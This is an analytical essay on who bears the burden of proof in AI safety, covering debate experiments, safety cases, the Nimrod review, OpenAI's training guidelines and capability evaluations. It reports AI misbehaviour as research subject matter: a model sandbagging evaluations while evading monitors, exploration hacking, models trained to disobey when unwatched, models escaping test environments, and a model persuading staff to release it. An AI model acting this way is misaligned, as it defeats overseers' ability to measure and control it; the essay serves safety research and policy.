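Overconfidence of this kind would undermine the rule Barnes and Christiano tried for ending debates, which made debaters give up part of their score to continue. If both debaters expect to win, both will keep giving up points to continue. A fixed number of turns would end the debate regardless of what the debaters believe.

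### When does a critic help the judge?

Critics not trained to win have less reason to bluff, so they offer a simpler test of whether criticism is useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired five debating models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the debating model proposed an answer, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. In the comparison condition, the first copy argued for its answer unopposed.

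The table shows the change in the judge's score out of 100, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Change with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
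| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, summarising the critic's view as if it were testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that both conditions have to hold. With only five pairings, this is a hypothesis, and general ability may explain part of the difference because the first three pairings were also the most capable. The third pairing's gain also depends on the judge's prompt, and a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points.

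Where the critic helped, it did so mostly by making the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. The rate of those errors fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. A regulator would want this improvement most if wrongly approving a dangerous model is much worse than wrongly blocking a safe one.

Replies again added little with capable judges. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who read only the opening statements agreed with judges who read the full debate on 94–99% of verdicts. Replies may still matter in training, where the critic can learn to exploit a judge over many rounds.

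A critic can also identify the correct answer but fail to persuade the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic in two ways. It became reasonably accurate when it only had to say whether a solution was correct, but improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too erratic to learn from. If such a critic bore the burden of persuasion, it would lose some disputes about errors it had already found.

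In all of these tasks, the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so it could check the critic's claims. But if a critic says that a developer's testers gave up too early, the judge may be unable to check this without the test logs. It could then only treat the claim as testimony, however good the critic is. This is another reason to make whoever holds the logs produce them.

### Human judges

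For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The share of participants who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards. When one AI argued for an assigned answer without an opponent, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

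The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Groups did better: when the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges mostly did not improve. Among those without an instilled belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance. Many of the AI judges started with high scores and had less room to improve than the people did. These results do not contradict those of Kenton and colleagues, who measured mainly whether debate produced a better solver. Carro and colleagues measured whether it produced a better verdict,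 which is closer to what a regulator needs. However, their debates had at most about 600 words, while a safety report can run to hundreds of pages.

People are also open to rhetorical tricks. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The new version might rely on an early impression, add length, use jargon or commit a logical fallacy, but it could not invent evidence. Among 369 participants, the rewriting shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick, whether or not that side was right. The effect of each individual trick was too uncertain to establish.

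The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. But they also told the debaters which tricks to use, and a model trained on human verdicts might find better ones. Only 88 participants correctly identified the side using a trick, and they chose that side less often than the other participants did (48% versus 63%).

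Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. The order never varied within a story, so the gap may reflect an advantage for the first speaker, or the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. A first-speaker advantage would be the opposite of the result for the trained critics, who had an advantage when they spoke second.

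Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive or opportunity. The first group may just have been more careful readers. Still, such an experiment could easily require critics to cite a specific piece of evidence for every objection, which would show whether a burden of production on the critic makes judges harder to fool.

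## Who must prove what in a safety case?

In a safety case, the developer writes out its whole argument before any critic replies, whereas the two sides in a debate take turns. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends safety cases for both companies' own rules and government regulation. The developer bears the burden of production, because without a document there is nothing to approve. It also bears the burden of persuasion, so an undecided approver should refuse.

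Suppose a developer admits that its new model knows enough to help someone make a nerve agent, and relies on a filter that blocks such requests. Its top claim is that members of the public cannot get help with chemical weapons from the model. That is true only if all three of these sub-claims are true:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The filter blocks requests for help with chemical weapons | Hired testers tried to get past it for 500 hours and failed | The testers wrote only in English |
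| Everyone who can reach the model reaches it through the filter | The engineers' list of services shows the filter on each one | One business customer has an exemption, and its staff share a password |
| Nobody can steal the model and run it without the filter | A security firm's audit found no way in | The auditors' scanning tool had crashed, so it could not have found one |

The exemption makes the second sub-claim false. The crashed tool discredits the evidence for the third. The testers did fail for 500 hours, so the objection about English applies only to the step from that evidence to the claim. Developers often don't write this step down. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A critic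 of such a case has to guess the developer's reasoning before she can challenge it.

The developer should also include the defeaters and explain how it has dealt with each one, or why that defeater doesn't matter. The developer has to answer objections that nobody has raised yet, whereas a murder prosecutor need not anticipate every possible defence.

No developer can remove every risk. British regulators ask for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop adding precautions once the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

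### The Nimrod's paper safety

Britain's nuclear industry introduced formal safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The offshore oil industry followed after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulations issued in 1992 required operators to have a safety case that the Health and Safety Executive had accepted. The armed forces adopted the method too, and in the early 2000s the manufacturer BAE Systems wrote a safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for more than 30 years.

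In September 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and had treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the result without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have exposed the fire hazard and prevented the deaths.

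Engineers call this "paper safety". The burden of persuasion was formally on the right party, but it had no effect because the judges were already persuaded. The threshold formula has the same weakness. If the standard allows at most a 1% chance of danger and the approver's initial estimate is 0.5%, the developer has met its burden before it writes the safety case.

### How critics get in, and when they must stop

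One remedy is to make the developer look for faults in its own case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed a method for this called eliminative argumentation in the 2010s. The developer lists reasons to doubt a claim and tries to eliminate them one at a time, instead of collecting support for the claim. Like the three in the table, these doubts can concern the claim, the evidence or the step between them. If repeating the filter tests in twenty languages eliminates one of the three doubts, the developer records its confidence as 1|3.

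Goodenough and colleagues warn against reading a score such as 3|10 (three of ten identified doubts eliminated) as a fraction. A critic who thinks of seven more doubts turns 3|3 into 3|10 without showing that anything is wrong. A developer can list 97 doubts that were never serious, dismiss them all, and report 97|100 while the three that matter remain. Eliminative argumentation gives critics a clear way to raise objections, but no rule for deciding when the list of doubts is complete.

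Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021, has something closer to a stopping rule. The developer aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that it has considered objections so thoroughly that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers as looking at a case from a positive view, a negative view and a view of the remaining risk. The developer can leave some doubts unresolved, but it must record them and assess how much harm they could do.

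A critic must raise a doubt that is credible and matters to the decision. If she points out that the audit report misspells the data centre's name, the developer can note the error without responding further. The approver can also fairly refuse to hear a doubt that is already on record unless the critic brings something new.

Somebody still has to decide which doubts are credible, and a developer who does this alone can produce another safety case like the Nimrod's. Small doubts also add up. If a case contains 200 residual doubts and each carries a 0.01% chance of disaster, the total could be as high as 2%, twice the limit in the earlier example. An approver can at least add up these risks if the doubts are on record.

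The cutoff for critics to raise doubts applies only to a particular decision, such as a release. Safety engineers keep a case up to date from the first design until the system is retired, so a doubt raised too late for the release can still count at the next review.

Barrett and colleagues also put a burden on the approver. They worry that decision-makers are under pressure to move quickly, and that AI can now write safety documents that look coherent even though no human understands the system. They propose that the approver claim in writing that she understands enough to make the decision. She would support this claim by showing that she can explain, challenge and revise the argument, reason with it and make predictions from it, and she would list what she does not understand. QinetiQ would have had to open the reports to meet this requirement. Barrett and colleagues have worked through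 the method for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They have also devised tests for the approver, but have not yet given them to anyone.

### A risk case beside the safety case

The doubts in a safety case are usually scattered and come from the people who wrote it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a decision-maker also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous. A critic could then present her objections as one connected argument.

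Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. But they add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Haddon-Cave had recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would think about danger instead of confirming that all was well. The ministry's refusal to replace safety cases with risk cases is therefore weak evidence against using both, with one opposing the other.

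A more serious problem is that a risk case can unintentionally shift the burden of persuasion. Someone who reads two opposing documents will naturally ask which is more convincing, and that amounts to a 50% standard. If a 1% chance of danger is enough to block the release, the critic has to establish only that 1%, and two equally convincing documents should block it. An approver who wants a risk case should say this in advance and give the critic access to the test logs.

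### Is it enough to find no fault?

The other main objection from Feakins and colleagues is that the developer's safety work begins too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. Engineers do run tests, such as firing birds at engines, but these are one step among many. In much of the work on AI safety cases, the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and offers this as the argument for release.

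Feakins and colleagues want developers to identify hazards before training starts and to record what they did about each one. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer might start by recording that it cannot remove all the relevant science from the training data. It could then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further protections because that training is imperfect, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. That person may also have to accept side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more.

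The timing of the burden matters because evidence can be lost. If a developer has to prove nothing until the release date, it may have no record of which training data it considered leaving out, and by then it is too late to choose differently. In *R v Davies*, the English court upheld a burden of proof on employers partly because they know which precautions they considered, but an AI developer will know this only if it kept a record.

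The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because an engineer can often calculate how a turbine blade will fail, but nobody can calculate how a model will behave from a list of decisions about its training. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about an engine, and a safety case for a model has to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering may not transfer to AI. Their objection is strongest against developers who offer only test results.

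### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI proposed moving the burden to an earlier stage in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). It argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI paused training of its newest models around the same time, after reports of AI agents getting into sensitive systems.

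Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines in detail. OpenAI was still putting them into practice and expected to change them. Three of the guidelines are rules about the burden of proof.

A colleague looks for holes in the safety documentation and writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. This guarantees a critic, which the Nimrod project lacked in practice. The critic has a burden of production because she must put her objections in writing, and she can't flood the team with one new question after another if she has to put them in a single report. The team must reply but, as Bu describes the rule, doesn't have to satisfy her. The senior reviewers decide whether a weak reply is good enough.

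The rule protects objections that reach the report. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives about security months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments. The executives told them the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. An employee with a similar warning today would need the dissenter to take it up, or would need to persuade someone that it undermines the whole case. OpenAI wants a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the whole case.

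Dissenters also have to feel safe to speak. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter to the company's oversight bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, written after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. They say the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but if colleagues have become more cautious, the dissenting report will lose much of its value whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

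The documentation goes to several senior reviewers, including a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them can veto the run, so the training team has to persuade them all. Suppose there are three reviewers, each of whom would wrongly approve 30% of dangerous runs and wrongly stop 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three would approve only 0.3³ = 2.7% of dangerous runs, but at least one would stop 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of safe runs. This trade-off is worthwhile if approving a dangerous run is much worse than delaying a safe one.

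Reviewers read the same document and face the same deadline, so they will often make the same mistake. The guidelines also make the research leaders in charge of a run responsible for its safety documentation, which counts in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the documentation seriously, but it may also leave one of the vetoes with someone who wants the run to go ahead. An undecided reviewer stops the run if every reviewer has to sign, but lets it continue if silence counts as consent, as an undecided FDA let new drugs go on sale before 1962.

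OpenAI wants monitoring that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour during training. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run pauses automatically. The default therefore goes against the developer, even if everyone involved is too busy or too nervous to object. But people can acknowledge an alert without dealing with it. A monitor that misses very little will usually raise many false alarms, and tired staff could end up clicking through hundreds of them. A second deadline, by which somebody must write down why the run can safely continue, would make the rule harder to satisfy by habit.

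### A safety case with empty boxes

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, sketched a safety case for a model trained through debate. The model would do AI research in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and send back a paper, and staff would then reset the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

| Claim | What is missing |
| --- | --- |
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play | Evidence that neither model avoided strategies that would have earned more reward |
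| When both play that well, the model is wrong in at most a small share of cases | Evidence that human judges make few systematic errors, and that small errors don't change the conclusion |
| The error rate will not rise during use | Evidence that the developer has set up continued training correctly |
| That error rate is too low to cause a disaster | Assurance that staff will follow the procedure and that the model can't tamper with it |

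Some of the evidence boxes in UK AISI's diagram are empty. One should support the claim that training could fail mainly through "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids strategies that would earn reward. UK AISI calls this claim "mostly a hunch". Another should hold evidence that the argument is stable. On these points the sketch doesn't meet even the burden of production. Elsewhere it meets that burden but not the burden of persuasion. For example, the evidence that training can find the best play at all is a theorem about much simpler games, and UK AISI describes this evidence as weak.

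UK AISI wrote the sketch to find research problems, and says that nobody could yet make a strong argument this way. The gaps in the sketch do less harm than the hazards left open in the Nimrod safety case did, because anyone can see the gaps and nobody is relying on the system.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published prover-estimator debate, the protocol the sketch relied on. Their proof does not show that training will find a good critic, so the first claim still lacks support.

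Exploration hacking looks hardest to rule out. The developer has to show that the model didn't know of a better strategy and choose not to try it, which comes close to a devil's proof. One commenter on the sketch described a model that knows a secret password. The developer could check the password if the model offered it, but would never find it by trial and error. The commenter argued that making sure a model reveals everything of this kind would be nearly as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

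UK AISI sees some reason for optimism because the problem is at least well defined. A developer only has to measure whether the model is passing up reward, not define "scheming". For instance, it could have a more trusted model attempt a task many times and see how much reward the best attempt earns. This would catch a model that is obviously holding back but not one that is hiding the password. A regulator could reasonably accept "all the checks anyone knows how to do", as the 1938 drug law did, but only where some undetected failures would be tolerable.

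Another commenter doubted that the model would stay in its data centre, because it might persuade people to let it out. The authors agreed in reply that the fourth claim was the weakest and that they had underemphasised the possibility that the set-up would fail.

### Why spot checks fail when every claim must hold

UK AISI's safety case holds only if all four of its claims are true, and the chemical weapons example likewise needs all three of its claims. A reviewer who is short of time might check a random sample of the claims. Li and colleagues' theorems about debate imply that a case that needs every claim to be true is at least as hard to check by sampling as any other combination of the same number of claims. This is an inference from the theorems, not a finding about real safety cases.

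Suppose a safety case rests on 40 detailed claims, and its conclusion fails if any one of them is false. If only one is false, a reviewer who checks 10 claims at random has a 25% chance of finding it, and she would have to check 38 to have a 95% chance. Now suppose the claims overlap so much in their support that the conclusion fails only if at least 10 are false. If the conclusion does fail, 10 random checks will find a false claim at least 96% of the time.

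If the steps of an argument are valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one of its claims is false. When an argument needs all 40 of its claims to be true, the reviewer has to be prepared for the hardest case, in which only one of them is false.

Doubts add up in the same way. If the approver will tolerate only a 1% chance that the top claim is false, and any of the 40 claims could make it false, the developer can be sure of meeting the standard only if the doubts about all 40 total no more than 1%. That allows an average of 0.025% per claim, and most tests of AI leave far more doubt than that.

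A developer can make a safety case more reliable by adding a second argument that would be sufficient on its own. UK AISI suggests combining the argument from debate with others, such as arguments from tests designed to elicit misbehaviour or from studies of the model's internal workings. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But errors are seldom independent when the same team writes both arguments about the same model. For example, if the model can recognise a test, every argument that relies on its behaviour in tests could be wrong.

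Sampling claims at random also makes poor use of a critic's knowledge of the system. She may already suspect, for example, that nobody tested the filter in Arabic. That is a good reason to let critics choose which claims to challenge, even if the procedure limits how many.

### Should developers argue for safety at all?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that public reporting should centre on risk reports rather than safety cases. A risk report, as he describes it in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), gathers the evidence about how much catastrophic risk a company is creating now and in the near future. He expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce mostly bad ones and to make employees less likely to look for evidence of danger. He also doubts that a developer's failure to demonstrate safety would alarm people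 enough to make them act.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence of risk, and that Greenblatt is describing paper safety. That is true in theory, but the Nimrod's safety case came out of the same engineering tradition and failed in the way Greenblatt fears. His worry about incentives therefore deserves more weight than they give it.

However, a risk report requires the developer to produce evidence but not to persuade anyone, so the report alone cannot settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's first risk report under its current policy is 104 pages long. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the report informs release decisions but does not automatically force one. That commentary also proposes a section on "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain why it left out each risk. A sentence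 or two would often be enough, and critics would no longer have to prove that an omission matters before getting an explanation.

A risk report can contain a safety case. Greenblatt accepts that developers might include one and have it criticised there, and that they should admit when they can no longer make a convincing case. Outside reviewers have already examined a document of this kind, Anthropic's first report on misalignment risk. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Samuel Bowman said that the reviewers wrote their own assessment, disagreed on some details and agreed that the risk was very low.

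Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI risks at the research organisation METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She also argues that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before people concentrate on checking safety cases. Publishing it would let competitors copy methods that work, and scientists who don't profit from faster progress could join the argument about standards. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

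Cotra wants the burden of production to come first, because a developer cannot persuade anyone of a claim that has no clear meaning. A supporter of safety cases could answer that writing one is a good way to make vague claims precise. A developer can say in a press release that its model is well monitored without giving details, but in a safety case it has to say what the monitors detect and how often they fail. UK AISI's empty boxes show that writing a safety case can expose missing evidence, but this works only if outsiders can see the boxes. OpenAI's guidelines give internal overseers and auditors access to the safety documentation, while the public gets the findings of investigations into serious incidents once those investigations end.

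Companies will withhold trade secrets, and when METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face, it published its methods but not its prompts or code. But even partial evidence makes a critic's job easier. For example, an outsider with the logs of the filter tests could see that every prompt was in English.

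## What does a capability evaluation prove when it finds nothing?

Much of the evidence in a safety case for AI comes from tests in which the model failed to do something dangerous. Such a null result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't look hard enough. In 2023 several people working on AI safety argued that the burden of proof was on the wrong side. Evaluation teams had begun to treat a model as safe if they found nothing, and some people said a company should be free to release any model in which outside testers had found no problem. This left a small team to prove that a model was dangerous, usually with less time and information than the company that built it.

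Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, made a similar complaint about companies' own safety policies. They wrote that a policy that lets a company build ever larger models until a test shows danger will "reverse the burden of proof", and that other high-risk industries don't work that way. They proposed forbidding training above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer gave positive evidence of safety.

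Critics replied that nobody could satisfy such a rule because nobody knew what a proof of safety for a large model would look like, so a law that demanded one would effectively ban AI development. If regulators didn't take the demand literally, companies might file thousands of pages that only a large compliance department could write, or prove something irrelevant, such as that the model never prints a racial slur. Miotti and Wasil had conceded the main difficulty when they wrote that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety".

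Other critics disliked the comparison with drug regulation because the FDA has kept good medicines from patients. They preferred aviation, where few people complain of too much caution. But an AI regulator will face the FDA's dilemma even if it copies the rules for aircraft. Excessive caution about aircraft mostly costs money, whereas delaying an AI model, like delaying a drug, can lead to deaths.

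### A limit on risk instead of a proof

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the demand for proof with limits on risk. A regulator would list the kinds of catastrophe it worries about and set a limit for each, and the developer would have to show that its activities keep the risk below that limit. The paper's example limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years.

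The developer could use evidence about the model's behaviour, internal workings or training. For example, a regulator might give the developer 100 models that behave identically in a set of tests, although some have been trained to disobey when nobody is watching. The developer would have to identify those models by examining their internals. It would also have to show that it can protect its own model from theft and respond to an emergency.

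This is a more reasonable demand than proof, but it is still hard to meet without failure rates like those engineers have for a reactor's parts. The proposed limit also doesn't specify a period, so 1 in 100,000 could mean per year or per model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, preferred a limit stated in words, because a number would suggest more precision than the tests can support. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends that developers demonstrate safety, and suggests that this could encourage them to release models in phases.

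### What 300 failures show

Suppose testers give a model 300 independent attempts at a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so a model with a success rate of 1% or more would rarely produce such a clean record. To find the highest rate that the testers can't exclude at the usual 95% level, set the chance of a clean record to 5%:

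(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

With 300 failures and no successes, the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 failures it is 0.1%. The testers would need 300,000 failures to lower it to 1 in 100,000.

Even that would not meet Wasil and colleagues' limit, which is on the risk of a catastrophe, because the bound covers only a single attempt. Attackers can try again, and if the true success rate is 1%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the attacker may not be able to tell which attempt succeeded, and identifying it could be the hardest part of making a weapon.

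The attempts also have to be independent. Thirty attempts at each of ten puzzles provide a lot of evidence about those ten but little about an eleventh, and one broken tool can cause all 300 failures.

Studies with human participants are usually far too small to give a tight bound. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Sixteen participants worked with the model on a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, and another 16 on one about rare earths. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even if all 32 people had worked alone, zero successes would be compatible with a success rate of up to 9%. But the scores are more informative than the count of successes, because a best score of 3 is much more reassuring than a set of 9s that all fell just short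 of success.

### Who must defend the assumptions?

The bound describes how the model performs in the test. To apply it outside the test, someone has to assume that the tasks represent the dangerous work, that the testers drew out the model's best performance (elicitation), that the model didn't fail on purpose (sandbagging), and that nobody will later make it more capable with better tools.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, give the developer the job of defending these assumptions. It would publish a list of them with its reasons, and outside experts would review it. If the reasons were inadequate, development would stop. Until someone has justified the assumptions, they argue, a null result supports no conclusion beyond the particular tests. They also consider which assumptions a developer could hope to justify, and their answer depends on whether the danger comes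 from people who misuse the model or from the model acting on its own:

| Assumption | Can a developer justify it for misuse? | Can it do so for a model acting on its own? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The testers have considered every route to harm | Perhaps, with help from experts | Much harder, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail at the real one | Perhaps, if the testers know the field as well as an attacker does | Nobody knows how, because the model may not need the skill they tested |
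| The testers saw the model's best performance | Perhaps, if they had more access than users will get | Nobody knows how, because the model may hold back |

Goemans and colleagues show how a developer might argue that its model is safe with respect to cyberattacks. Their template uses an inability argument, in which the developer argues that a model is safe because it couldn't do the harmful thing even without safeguards. One claim in the template is that the model can't raise a person with some technical knowledge to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Testers can't attack a real power station, so they use puzzles in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a vulnerable system.

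The developer then has to show that these puzzles predict real skill, for instance by measuring how well novices and apprentices do on them unaided. Goemans and colleagues list an obvious defeater, that testers under commercial pressure may choose puzzles the model is bad at. Since the developer chose the tasks, it should have to support the choice before anyone asks, as with an ordinary premise in Carneades.

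The burden of proof for elicitation is harder to assign. Requiring the developer to prove that no better prompt exists would be a devil's proof, a demand no one could meet. The strictest standard in the template is more manageable. The developer must keep trying new prompts, tools and extra training until no known method would predictably bring a large improvement, and independent reviewers must read the records. After that, a critic should have to name something the developer left out. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 did this when they objected that the model had fewer resources than the human participants. Anthropic could answer them by rerunning the test with a bigger budget.

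A developer can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet, but it can leave a margin for them. If apprentices solve 60% of the puzzles and the developer expects future tools to add at most 20 points, the model should have to score below 40% today. The developer has to defend the 20-point estimate and should repeat the tests when better tools appear. Retesting helps less when anyone can download the model, because the developer can't withdraw it after a bad result. Goemans and colleagues note that even developers who can withdraw a model have strong incentives not to.

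In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the day could sandbag, and a critic who raised the possibility had little evidence for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. Astra did this when OpenAI's researchers pushed it to evade the monitors, which doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But the critic now has a specific reason to suspect sandbagging, so the developer should have to respond. One response is to train the model further on examples of correct solutions, which makes it harder for the model to keep underperforming. Goemans and colleagues warn that this can miss abilities if the examples are poor, and that a hostile government may have better ones.

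Some claims in their template have no support, including the claim that it identifies every important cause of under-elicitation. The template marks these claims as assumptions, so an approver can at least see what she is accepting.

### When a test cannot settle the matter

Testers often get an unclear result, somewhere between "the model can do this" and "the model is nowhere near it". Some rules require stronger safeguards only when a test shows danger. Under these rules, a model with an unclear result keeps its ordinary safeguards, and the burden of persuasion falls on whoever suspects danger. Other rules require stronger safeguards unless a test rules danger out, so the same model gets them, and the burden falls on the developer.

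In 2025, Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the developer. In its announcement, Anthropic said it required stronger protections for a model that had reached a capability threshold, and for one it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The threshold was the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

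The company's decision on Claude Opus 4 that May shows how the rule worked. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold, although it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, had improved a little more but still wasn't close to the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic explained that the closer a model is to the threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status, and turned on the stronger protections without waiting to determine whether Opus 4 needed them.

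The protections included classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers as they come in and block dangerous ones. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. Anthropic also had to determine that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, and it did. The company therefore met its burden of proof at the higher threshold but not at the lower one.

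The rule was tolerable because the default was to release the model with safeguards, which Anthropic could remove if later tests showed they weren't needed. A regulator who could only allow or forbid the release would have found it much harder to act on the same evidence.

Having the safeguards ready also helped. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections whether or not it had shown that they were necessary, so admitting doubt about Opus 4 had little downside. A company without safeguards ready would have had a reason to find its model far below the threshold, and Anthropic was judging its own model. The announcement describes the decision partly as required and partly as caution that the policy "allows", which suggests that other managers could have read the same results as a pass.

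In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, although the company said it lacked "definitive evidence" of the danger.

### How companies word their findings now

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

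OpenAI settled the question 25 days later. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws, and during it the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level and released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

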